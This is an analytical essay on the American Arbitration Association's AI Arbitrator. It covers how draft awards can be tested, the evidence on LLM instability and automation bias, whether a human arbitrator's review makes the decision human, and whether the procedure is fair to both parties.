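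If the system looks up past awards, the AAA can delete a bad one and could log which awards the software consulted for each draft, but an award neither party has seen can influence their case. If the AAA fine-tuned the model on past awards instead, a bad award's influence would stay in the weights until someone retrained the model, and moving to a new OpenAI model would probably mean tuning again. With either method, a new base model can change the drafts. The AAA accepts that organisations have to revalidate such systems after an upgrade and notes that many have no repeatable way of doing so.

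### Testing a draft without an answer key

Testers can't check a draft award against an agreed correct answer, because two capable arbitrators could read the project manager's email and disagree about whether the contractor gave up its right to a signed approval. Testers therefore have to measure things that tend to accompany correct decisions.

One way to test the AI is to give it the file of a case that an arbitrator has already decided and compare the results. This is a fair test only if the developers kept that case out of everything they used to build the system. McKinsey describes the annotated cases as a foundation for both building and evaluating the tool, but doesn't mention whether the AAA set some aside for testing. The comparison also has to cover the amount awarded, because the AI could pick the same winner as the arbitrator but give the subcontractor $20,000 instead of $48,000.

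Raw agreement can make a system look better than it is. Suppose claimants won 80 of 100 past cases and the AI also finds for the claimant in 80. If the AI had picked its 80 at random, it would still match the arbitrators in about 68 cases (64 shared wins and 4 shared losses). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

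If the AI and the arbitrators agree in 86 of the 100 cases, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An institution could truthfully advertise "86% agreement", but a party would probably take it to mean more than it does.

Testing the AI by whether it matches past awards also rewards it for repeating arbitrators' mistakes. A better test is to have several arbitrators decide the same file without seeing the AI's draft or each other's work. The range of their decisions shows how much room the case leaves for judgment, and evaluators can then compare the AI's result with that range.

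The AAA's one claim of this kind, made to Feiner, is that when an arbitrator disagrees with the AI's result, another human arbitrator would be about as likely to disagree with that arbitrator. Feiner's article gives no rate or number of cases, and it doesn't specify whether a different amount counts as disagreement or only a different winner. If the claim is based on arbitrators who had seen the AI's draft, it probably understates the disagreement, because people tend to accept a machine's output.

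Even good evidence that an AI disagrees with arbitrators no more often than they disagree with each other would not rule out a consistent bias against one kind of claim. Suppose each arbitrator departs from the majority view in 10% of cases, independently of the others. Any two of them will then disagree in 18% of cases. An AI that also disagrees with each arbitrator in 18% of cases departs from the majority view as often as they do. But while the arbitrators' departures are scattered, the AI's 10% could consist of every case in which a site manager gave an informal go-ahead. Every subcontractor with such a claim would then start with a draft decision against them.

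### How much people disagree

A few figures on human disagreement exist, but none comes from construction arbitration. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyzes data from an experiment by the legal scholar Choi, in which people and language models judged the ordinary meaning of contested statements, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, while GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were between 19.7 and 24.1 points from it. On these questions, a model came about as close to the average as one person picked at random. That is respectable, but it doesn't justify treating the model's answer as the general view.

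*Generative Gap Filling* also reports that people disagree with each other much more than models do, even when the models come from different companies and receive differently worded prompts. This weakens a proposal in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* to have several models, perhaps dozens, decide a dispute together so that their leanings average out. Averaging works when errors point in different directions. If the models mostly lean the same way, the panel will too, and its unanimity will look like strong support for the decision.

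McCormack often points out that human decision-makers make mistakes. She told The Verge that DNA exonerations imply errors in 3 to 5% of criminal convictions, and called the rate at which appeal courts reverse lower courts quite high, without giving a number. Her point is reasonable, but neither rate is a good baseline for a $48,000 wiring dispute, because criminal cases often have juries and losing parties tend to appeal the decisions that look doubtful.

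Direct evidence of how consistently judges decide is scarce, partly because judges don't like being tested. *The Judge Variable* (2025) says it is impractical to recruit them to decide the same cases, since they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Its researchers instead train one model on each judge's past decisions and another on the decisions of many judges, then compare the models' outputs on the same case. The AAA could test consistency more easily by paying five arbitrators on its own panel to decide the same closed file.

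### Rerunning and rewording a case

A reliable system should give the same answer when it receives the same file twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 questions drawn from real cases. Each set out the facts, the two parties' competing arguments and the question of who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again. This happened even when the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, was set to zero.

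When an arbitrator has the AI redo an analysis, an unstable system could change more than it needs to. In the warehouse case, taking the loading-bay door out of the back-charge only required changing the $11,000 to $7,000, but an unstable system might also alter a paragraph on the cause of the crack that the arbitrator had already read and accepted.

An arbitrator who sees only one confidently worded draft can't tell whether the AI would reach the same result if run again. Knowing how much its answers vary could help. If the AI ran the waiver issue 20 times and found for the contractor in seven, the arbitrator would have good reason to treat the issue as close and think it through from the beginning.

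Testers can also change things that shouldn't matter, like the order of the exhibits or the names of the companies. It is harder to say how much the quality of the writing should matter, because good advocacy is supposed to have some effect. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a test of advocacy, with models of differing ability as advocates and 20 model set-ups as judges. The judges include larger and smaller models from the same family, and the same models with more or less reasoning effort. The effect of advocacy is important in documents-only arbitration, where a subcontractor who writes its own position statement may face a contractor with a law firm.

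### Checking the draft against the file

Citations are the easiest part of a draft to test. A checker can see whether each cited exhibit exists and supports the sentence that relies on it. Omissions take longer to find, because the checker has to read the exhibits that the draft left out. The AI made this sort of error with the loading-bay door, when it cited a real invoice with the right total but overlooked one line.

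Retrieval, in which a tool looks up sources before answering, reduces invented citations but does not eliminate them. Feiner describes research from 2025 on the retrieval-based AI tools of LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two leading legal research services. The researchers found that hallucinations persisted "at significant levels", although the tools did better than general-purpose models. Both companies replied that they had changed their products substantially since the tests, so the old error rates shouldn't be applied to the current versions.

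The American Arbitration Association (AAA) gives its AI a narrower task than legal research. The AAA's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* calls documents-only construction disputes "closed-universe" cases, meaning that everything the AI needs is in the file. A program can confirm that Exhibit 12 exists and contains the words the draft quotes from it, but judging whether "go ahead with the extra feeds" amounts to approval of a price is harder to automate.

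### What the AAA has released about accuracy

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has described its testing in general terms. In its launch announcement, it promised to benchmark drafts against expert human judgment and said that construction lawyers and arbitrators had given continuous feedback during development. The March 2026 article also mentions performance scoring and monitoring for any decline in quality. *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator*, which the AAA published in June, lists hallucinated citations, unsupported conclusions and confident errors as known risks of unguided AI.

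None of these documents reports a score for reliability, such as how often drafts match the awards in cases held back for testing, how often the result changes on a rerun, or how many citations fail a check. The American Arbitration Association's product page gives percentages for time and money saved, but none for accuracy. In these accounts, the closest the association comes to reporting a result on the quality of decisions is the claim about disagreement between arbitrators.

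When The Verge interviewed McCormack in February 2026, the service had only one case on its docket, so any earlier results must have come from pilots and trial runs. That month, Akin promised another briefing once there was more reliable data on the perceived quality of awards. As the caseload grows, the AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the winner or the amount in the AI's draft. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators aren't checking them closely.

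### Experiments with AI judges

Other researchers have published tests of general language models. Their results don't measure the AAA's system, which adds its own prompts, agents and reference material, but they give some idea of how the underlying technology handles a legal dispute.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier decisions on the same point). The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as did law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

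The pattern held in later experiments that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One experiment concerned choice of law, which determines which state's or country's law governs a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. Posner calls this way of judging formalist because it follows the legal rules and sets aside other considerations. He is not sure it is a virtue, and asked whether people would want law students to be judges.

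For a small payment dispute, many businesses would probably be happy with a law student who never made mistakes. Sympathy for an unpaid subcontractor is not supposed to decide a contract case. Formalism also doesn't require reading the contract literally. Waiver is a legal rule, so a formalist judge could still find that the contractor gave up its right to a signature. Losing an arbitrator's knowledge of the trade might matter more. An experienced construction arbitrator knows what "paperwork to follow" usually means on a building site, which may appear nowhere in the file.

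Models have done worse at writing a full judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several of them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Factual correctness averaged 72%, and the accuracy of legal reasoning was below 40%. The judges who marked the exams found "cardinal errors" of logic and procedure and would have disqualified one model. When the researchers had another language model mark the same exams, its marks differed substantially from the judges', which matters for any institution that uses one AI to score another's drafts. The researchers still estimated that supervised use could make preliminary analysis and drafting 30 to 40% more efficient.

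*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, provides the most important finding for a reviewing arbitrator. It compared human annotators' scores for how comprehensive the models' reasoning was with whether each model predicted the court's actual decision. Over 60 combinations of case and test setting, the correlation was 0.08, close to zero. Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, because the annotators agreed with each other on most points. With only 60 observations, the data would also fit a modest correlation of up to about 0.3, and the court's decision is not the only defensible answer in every case. Still, thoroughness and good organisation are weak evidence that a draft decision is correct.

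Posner also questions whether the legal argument a model gives for its result, however plausible, is what produced that result. This is less of a problem in arbitration than it sounds, because the arbitrator can check the stated reasons against the contract and the exhibits, however the model arrived at them. But asking the AI why it preferred one invoice to another may not reveal where it went wrong.

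### Which findings are out of date

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results shouldn't be read as rates for current systems. The Polish exam scores are also out of date. Since the choice-of-law experiment, the general claim that language models cannot apply legal rules reliably no longer holds, at least where the rules lead to a definite answer. The formalism that Posner and Saran first saw in GPT-4o reappeared in the later experiments, so that finding is less dated.

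It is less clear that the instability has gone. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions with a respectable argument on each side, and perfect consistency on a question with a definite answer does not show that a model would be stable on questions like theirs. A current model would probably have no trouble with the rule that extra work needs written approval, but whether one short email waived that rule is closer to the questions on which the older models changed sides.

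Disputed facts pose a different problem. Linna and Linna point out that giving a model more legal texts does not help it determine whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. When the evidence doesn't settle a point, a judge applies the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses. Suppose nobody photographed the warehouse floor before the electricians brought in their lift. The contractor has to prove that the lift cracked the floor, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the contractor recovers nothing. A draft that allowed the contractor $3,500 of the $7,000 repair cost would look fair but be legally wrong. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases and taking on complex ones as methods improve, which is roughly what the AAA has done.

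### What past awards carry over

AAA executive Svetlana Gitman says the association's system is meant to "replicate a human judgment" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!*, 2025). If it succeeds, two subcontractors with the same clause and the same kind of email should get the same answer, whichever arbitrator signs the award. McCormack told The Verge that a more predictable legal system would have fewer disputes, because businesses could plan around the rules.

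The same process can preserve mistakes. When a court gets the law wrong, a higher court may reverse the decision, and later readers can see the reversal. Courts rarely reopen the merits of an arbitration award, so the AAA's collection probably includes some wrong decisions that aren't marked as wrong. The experts who annotated the cases may have caught a few, but outsiders can't easily look for the rest because the awards are confidential.

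The collection is also a selective sample. Parties who settle never get an award, and they may settle most often when the answer is obvious. The remaining disputes are more often ones that both sides thought they could win. Awards also contain only the reasons an arbitrator was willing to write down. Posner makes this point about court judgments, which he calls the "official story" of the law. An arbitrator who privately found a contractor's records too tidy to be believed might write only that the claim lacked support. A system trained on that award would learn the conclusion without the suspicion that led to it.

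Some inherited patterns could favour one kind of party. Feiner recalls a 2016 ProPublica investigation of software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The software rated Black defendants as high-risk disproportionately often compared with white defendants, even after ProPublica controlled for criminal history and age. In construction, past arbitrators may have given more weight to a large contractor's printed cost reports than to a small firm's handwritten timesheets, sometimes with good reason and sometimes out of habit. Akin, a law firm, writes that the AAA reports having detected and corrected biases, but Akin does not specify which ones or how. A simple test would be to swap the two companies' names and descriptions, without changing the evidence, and see whether the amount awarded changes.

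Old awards can also mislead because the law has since changed or differs from state to state. An award from 2014 may apply a payment statute that the legislature has since amended, or come from a state whose courts enforce written-approval clauses more strictly. Linna and Linna write that a legal AI has to choose the version of the law in force at the time of the events. The parties' own citations help if they refer to the correct version.

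The AI may be least reliable when an argument is new. Suppose the warehouse contractor's project manager had approved the extra circuits by tapping a button in a site-management app, and the subcontractor argued that the tap counted as a signature. Most past disputes about missing approvals would have involved paper forms and emails, so a search for similar awards would find many in which the subcontractor lost because there was no signature, and few or none that considered the app. The system could still reach the right answer, as a capable model often will when a party states the argument clearly, but those examples would make it more likely to reject the argument. That effect would get stronger if the AAA added AI-drafted awards to the collection, because the system would then be learning from its own earlier answers.

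## Does the human arbitrator's review make the decision a human one?

A mistake in an AI-drafted award does no harm if someone finds it before the arbitrator signs. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) relies on the parties, the human arbitrator and its own staff to find such mistakes, and it describes the result on its product page as "100% Human Judgment". These people see different documents at different times, so they catch different errors.

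### Four kinds of oversight

The parties check the AI's summaries first. They know what happened on the site and have money at stake, so they are well placed to spot a wrong date, a missing claim or a misdescribed exhibit. But a party has little reason to mention a mistake that helps it. The parties also never see the AI's legal analysis or calculations, so they can't catch mistakes in those.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the arbitrator's first task, which is to read the summaries and the parties' comments and confirm the structure of the award before the AI drafts it. This is the time to add a missing issue, such as waiver, because a correction here affects everything the AI writes afterwards. But an arbitrator who works only from the summaries won't add an issue that arises from a clause they left out.

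Reviewing the draft is the broadest check. The arbitrator has the whole file by then and can catch a wrong sum, a finding without evidence or a misreading of the contract. How many of these errors they catch depends on how much of the file they read. *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also says the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators scrutinise the underlying case information.

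Audits by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) can catch patterns across cases that an arbitrator who sees only one draft would miss, such as a consistent bias against informal go-aheads. *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides by the AAA's technology chief, Diana Didia, lists a pre-launch evaluation against completed cases, continuing review through arbitrators' edits, and the ability to pause expansion. The slides set "human parity" as the benchmark but give no figures. These audits usually come too late for the parties whose cases revealed the pattern.

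The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says it also has an AI Governance Committee, which oversees compliance, ethics and model outputs. Jennifer Reeves, a lawyer who previously led AI projects at Quinn Emanuel, became its chair in May 2026. The committee's remit covers every AI system the organisation develops or uses, so the AI Arbitrator is one of many (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Reeves's priorities include a risk registry. In the AAA's *Why AI Governance Matters Now*, she explained that the registry will document each system, its assessment against frameworks like the EU AI Act, and how the AAA made its decisions.

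A registry would help an outsider find out why the AAA approved a new version of the software, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in one subcontractor's award. The committee also belongs to the organisation that sells the service, and Reeves works under the AAA's general counsel. An outside auditor with access to the drafts would be more convincing.

### What a summary can leave out

In another version of the warehouse case, with the same $48,000 claim and $11,000 counterclaim, the arbitrator reads the AI's summaries carefully but doesn't open the exhibits.

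| Exhibit | AI's summary | What the exhibit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Timesheets | 300 hours on the extra circuits at $100 an hour | 50 of the hours were for lighting in the original contract |
| Repair invoice | $11,000 for damage caused by the lift | $4,000 of it was for a loading-bay door |
| Contract | Extra work requires written approval | Informal instructions do not waive that requirement |

Someone who had not seen the exhibits would notice nothing wrong in the middle column. The description of the timesheets could even have come from the subcontractor, since each party can edit the AI's description of its own documents.

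On the summaries alone, the contractor owes a net $37,000 before costs. With the timesheets and the invoice corrected, it owes $36,000 ($43,000 less $7,000). The two mistakes nearly cancel out, so an arbitrator who only checks whether the total looks reasonable will probably sign the award.

The contract clause matters more. If the arbitrator enforces it, the subcontractor recovers nothing and owes $7,000. The subcontractor might still win, because many US courts hold that a party can waive even a clause like this one, but the arbitrator would first have to consider the point. A contractor with a good lawyer would raise the omission at the feedback stage, but one without might assume that the arbitrator will read the contract.

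### Two descriptions of who decides

The American Arbitration Association tells prospective users that a human always decides the outcome, but under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI.

These descriptions are legally compatible, because the outcome is whatever the arbitrator signs. But a signature does not show whether the result came from the arbitrator's own view of the evidence.

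One way to tell is to ask what the arbitrator would have done if the AI had drafted the award the other way. If the arbitrator would have rewritten a draft in the contractor's favour, then the arbitrator decided the case for the subcontractor. If the arbitrator would have signed either draft, the AI decided it. By this standard, the AI has the most influence in close cases, where even a careful arbitrator could accept a well-argued draft for either side.

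### The argument that review is a real decision

The arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft, including who wins. Judges have a similar power over their law clerks' drafts, and few people think a clerk who wrote the first version decided the case. A small documents-only case has a short file, so an experienced construction lawyer could read all of it.

The comparison with clerks has limits. A judge often tells the clerk how the case should come out before the clerk starts writing, and can ask what the clerk found difficult. On the AAA's platform, the AI analyses each issue before the arbitrator comments.

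The arbitrator also takes personal responsibility for the award, but mostly risks only their professional reputation. R-12 of the American Arbitration Association rules shields the arbitrator from liability for any act or omission connected with the case, as is common for arbitrators in the United States. The parties can't call the arbitrator to testify either, so a losing party will have trouble finding out whether the arbitrator opened the exhibits.

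Arbitrators in AI-led cases are trained to review AI-generated analyses, and some helped test the system. Mike Pipkin, a construction lawyer with more than 35 years of experience and an arbitrator on the service's panel, spent part of 2025 checking its outputs and the logic of each step. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, he writes that the developers incorporated the testers' feedback week after week, which helped turn scepticism into trust. According to the American Arbitration Association, feedback from other arbitrators in the pilot changed how the AI identifies claims and evaluates evidence.

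Pipkin's account is useful evidence that experienced people examined the system and had some influence on it. But the AAA published it in February 2026, and Quinn Emanuel reported that the service had not issued its first award by March. The account therefore describes testing, when the reviewers' only task was to find faults. An arbitrator in a live case also has to resolve the dispute, and may look less hard for the system's mistakes if they already trust it.

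*The AI Arbitrator*, an essay the American Arbitration Association (AAA) published in May, directly answers the charge of rubber-stamping. Its author prefers to believe that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That seems plausible for the first few dozen cases, but the argument is weaker for the five-hundredth, when the work is no longer an experiment.

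### The argument that review may become approval

The arbitrator reads the AI's account of the case before forming their own, and the award is due within five business days of the feedback deadline. Careful review also takes up some of the time the service is supposed to save. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how arbitrators can check the AI's output without losing that advantage.

The flat $2,500 fee adds to the pressure. Reading a 150-page file at two minutes a page takes five hours, which at $400 an hour would use $2,000 of the fee. If the arbitrator receives a fixed share of the fee, every extra hour of checking lowers their hourly pay.

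The American Arbitration Association (AAA) expects the AI to speed up cases and increase their number, giving arbitrators more work. A sceptical lawyer writing for Mondaq in March 2026 asked how involved arbitrators will remain once high caseloads become routine, and whether experienced arbitrators will want to spend their days reading AI-written awards. The lawyer also complained that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions.

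In March 2025 the AAA told arbitrators, in general guidance on AI tools, to cross-check AI outputs against primary sources and keep complete control over the decision, according to Mondaq's later comparison of institutions. An arbitrator who followed this guidance would open the repair invoice. But the AI-led rules require only that the arbitrator review the draft and act diligently and in good faith, and they set no minimum for what the arbitrator must read.

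The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) wants the human to be an active editor rather than a "passive endorser". Most people, including the AAA, would agree, but it is harder to know which of the two a busy professional tends to become.

### Evidence from professionals who review AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a professional's answer with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on human oversight in the EU, cites a review of this work, *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012). The review found that people given wrong computer advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who worked without computer advice.

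Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but their accuracy still drops sharply. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

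In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

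Of these experiments, this one is closest to the arbitrator's position, since the doctors had written files, fluent AI advice and special training. It shows that trained professionals can still follow bad advice, so the AAA's training doesn't by itself show that its arbitrators catch the AI's mistakes. The result doesn't show that training is useless, because both groups had it.

Anchoring is a related problem, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases found in jurors and professional judges. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested it on 167 US magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind*. The judges read about a seriously injured plaintiff and estimated the damages. Some first ruled on a meritless request to dismiss the case for being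 worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

The $75,000 figure contained almost no information about the plaintiff's injuries, yet it lowered the judges' awards by 29%. A figure of $48,000 in a draft award comes with reasons and exhibit numbers, so it could well influence the arbitrator more. Some of that influence would be justified, because a reasoned estimate, unlike a meritless request, is a kind of evidence.

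Judges don't always follow a machine's advice, though. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court received a computer-generated risk assessment for a random selection of arrested people. In the early data, the assessments had little overall effect on the judge's release decisions. But a judge who receives a risk score still has to make and explain the decision, while an arbitrator who receives a finished draft has much less to do if they agree with it, which makes agreeing easier.

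Arbitrators have some advantages over the people in the medical experiments. They have days rather than minutes to decide, they can check each finding against a document, and the parties have already objected to parts of the summary. These advantages probably weaken automation bias in AI-led cases, but only for arbitrators who use them.

The AI's explanations may not help as much as they seem to. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people had AI assistance with tasks that included questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations are useful mainly when they let a person check the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study done with the Los Angeles Superior Court, cites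 both. A link to the relevant line of the repair invoice would therefore help an arbitrator more than another paragraph of reasoning about the floor.

### Good decisions with weak review

Awards can be good even when review is weak. In an invented example, arbitrators working alone get 15 of every 100 cases wrong, and the AI's drafts are wrong in 10. Reviewers correct only four of those 10 bad drafts and spoil two good ones. That leaves eight wrong awards, fewer than either the arbitrators or the AI would produce alone.

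A party that cares only about accuracy should be happy with that arrangement. But the arbitrators have changed just six results out of 100, and the AI has effectively decided most of the rest. The AAA could defend this if it had the data to support it, but it would be harder to describe as human judgment assisted by software.

On present evidence, the AAA's procedure allows the human arbitrator to decide the case but does not ensure it. An arbitrator who reads the exhibits and checks the draft against them has decided the case in any ordinary sense, but if the arbitrator only reads the summaries and corrects the prose, they have approved the AI's decision. Someone reading the award may be unable to tell which happened.

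### How to make the review stronger

After reading the parties' submissions, the arbitrator could enter a provisional winner and a rough amount for each claim before the platform shows the AI's analysis. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested a similar sequence with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, and the extra step did not lengthen the task.

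The radiologists also agreed with the AI less often when it was right, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So this design makes the decision more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Independence is still worth having for an institution that promises human judgment. The design would also leave a record of how often the AI changed the arbitrator's mind.

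The obvious remedy for incomplete summaries is for the arbitrator to read the exhibits. The platform could require the arbitrator to open the contract and every exhibit the draft cites before signing. A log would show which files were never opened, but it couldn't prove that the arbitrator read the others. The experiments above did not test this rule, but it could help because some errors, like the 50 hours of lighting work, appear only in the exhibits.

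The AAA already uses arbitrators' edits to monitor the system, according to Didia's slides. To learn much from them, it would need to distinguish edits that fix punctuation, change the amount awarded, or change who wins. It should also count edits to the issues and analyses, because an arbitrator who corrects the waiver question early may have nothing left to change in the draft. Even then, edits could fall simply because arbitrators had stopped checking closely.

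Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose, would help with that. Airport security software does the same thing when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the AI's drafts improve, its mistakes will become rarer and arbitrators may get worse at noticing them.

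The AAA could plant errors in drafts for closed cases and mix these drafts into arbitrators' training throughout the year. Planting errors in live cases would be riskier because a software fault could leave a false finding in a binding award. The AAA could also use closed cases to test whether the arbitrators' review decides the outcome. It could give a group of arbitrators the same file, half with a draft for the claimant and half with an equally well-written draft for the respondent. If the awards followed the drafts, the arbitrators' review would not be deciding those cases.

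Published revision rates would be much more informative if they were reported with the share of deliberately planted errors that arbitrators catch. If arbitrators catch 60% of planted errors and correct the result in 6% of live cases, then about 10% of drafts had the wrong result (0.06 / 0.60) and about 4% of awards still do. This estimate assumes that the arbitrators' corrections are right and that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. Real errors are probably harder to find, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one, so the true share of wrong awards would be higher.

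## Is the procedure fair to both parties?

An award can be correct and still come from an unfair procedure. Suppose the human arbitrator in the warehouse case rejects the subcontractor's $48,000 claim for a sound legal reason but never opens its reply. The subcontractor has a legitimate complaint, even if the reply would not have changed the outcome. A Best Lawyers commentary on the AI Arbitrator points out that most parties know they might lose, and that they often judge fairness by whether someone heard and considered their concerns.

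To be fair, an arbitration must give each party notice of the case in time to respond, and a real chance to present its own case and answer the other side's on equal terms. The decision-maker must be impartial, and many legal systems also expect reasons for the decision. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a US law firm, lists "equality of arms" among the guarantees at stake when AI takes part in decisions. The phrase means that neither side should be at a serious disadvantage in presenting its case.

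These standards allow cheap procedures. A $48,000 dispute doesn't justify weeks of hearings, so an AI-led case should be compared with an ordinary documents-only arbitration rather than a trial. But Linna and Linna point out that parties to a court case can have the judge's reasoning checked on appeal. Arbitration offers little such review, so the procedure has to be fair the first time.

### Answering the other side

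The AI-led timetable gives both parties the same number of days for each submission, but it doesn't always let them answer each other's evidence. Under R-6 of the American Arbitration Association's current rules, the claimant's reply may include new evidence for its original claim. The respondent can then answer only what the reply says about a counterclaim, and a respondent without a counterclaim gets no further submission.

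Suppose the subcontractor waits until its reply to file a text message in which the project manager accepted the $48,000 price. The contractor has a later message withdrawing that acceptance, but has no submission left in which to file it. It could mention the message at the feedback stage, but the arbitrator can consider only evidence from the submissions. The contractor could do much the same with its counterclaim by saving its best photograph of the floor for the last round. The rule is fairly even-handed when both sides have claims, but it lets each side hold evidence back until the other can't respond.

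Courts often ignore new evidence in a reply or let the other side respond to it. The AAA or the arbitrator could do the same under their general power to handle situations the rules don't cover, but the affected party would have to know to ask.

The feedback stage has a related weakness, because the rules don't entitle either party to see or answer the other's comments. In the warehouse case, the arbitrator added the issue of waiver after the subcontractor commented, and the subcontractor won the $48,000 on that issue. If the subcontractor had not also argued waiver in its submissions, the contractor might have learned of the point only from the award, too late to cite a clause saying that informal instructions don't waive the requirement of written approval.

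The rules also include no step for one party to request documents from the other. The subcontractor may suspect that the project manager emailed his boss about the price, but it has no clear way to get that email. Low-cost arbitration procedures often restrict such requests, so this omission has more to do with cost than with AI.

One advantage of the AI-led procedure over an ordinary documents-only case is that parties can catch misunderstandings before the award by reviewing the summaries. Mayer Brown notes that parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator misunderstood their evidence or arguments. Diana Didia, the AAA's technology chief, makes a stronger claim for the process, saying that everyone "feels heard" (American Arbitration Association, 2025). However, an accurate summary shows only that the software has picked up a party's argument, not that the arbitrator has weighed it.

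### The analyses and draft that parties never see

The parties see the AI's summaries but not its analyses of the issues or its draft award. Before the launch, Lisa Renee Pomerantz asked in an online discussion hosted by ACR-GNY, a New York association for dispute resolution professionals, whether parties would be able to comment on the draft. She thought their comments could help the human arbitrator.

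The American Arbitration Association maintains that the process is "not a black box" because the parties can check how the AI has summarised their submissions. That check doesn't cover the analysis that follows. A subcontractor could confirm that the AI had described a repair invoice correctly and still lose $4,000 because the later analysis charged it for a loading-bay door.

A better defence of keeping the draft private is that arbitrators don't normally show their drafts to the parties either. A party that saw a draft against it would try to reargue the case, and the other side would want to respond. Three lawyers at Winston & Strawn, writing in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, accept that keeping the draft private may be fine for routine cases. They think that in complex cases the arbitrator may need to disclose the draft, or at least the AI's role and reasoning and how far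 the arbitrator relied on them. Omer Er, another contributor, wants disclosure of the AI's involvement and its dataset to be compulsory, even if the parties would agree to do without it.

Withholding the draft isn't unfair by the standards of ordinary arbitration. But a human's draft is kept private partly so that the arbitrator can think freely and change their mind, which is a reason to withhold the arbitrator's edits but not the AI's first analysis. The AAA could show the parties that analysis and give them two business days to report factual errors, citing exhibit numbers and making no new arguments. English judges do something similar when they send lawyers a draft judgment to check for minor errors. The subcontractor would probably have caught the error about the loading-bay door, although the AAA would have to fit the two days into an already short schedule.

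### Points that neither side argued

Suppose the warehouse contract requires the subcontractor to give notice of extra costs within 14 days, and it took 20 days. Neither side mentions the clause, but the AI finds it in the contract and drafts an award rejecting the $48,000 claim. The subcontractor could have shown that the contractor regularly accepted late notices, but it had no reason to think those earlier notices mattered.

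R-6(c) offers some protection here by limiting the AI and the human arbitrator to the "position, argument, and evidence" in the parties' submissions. The contract is in evidence, but neither party has argued that the notice was late, so on a natural reading the arbitrator should leave the point out.

Whether the AI may use law that neither party cited is less clear. R-6(c) does not mention legal authority, though the parties may submit it. In its June 2026 statement, the American Arbitration Association describes a good arbitrator as applying the "relevant rules and law presented". Taken literally, this means a subcontractor without a lawyer could lose a good waiver argument for not citing a case. If the AI supplies the missing case, the subcontractor gets a better decision, but the contractor can't point out if the case comes from another state.

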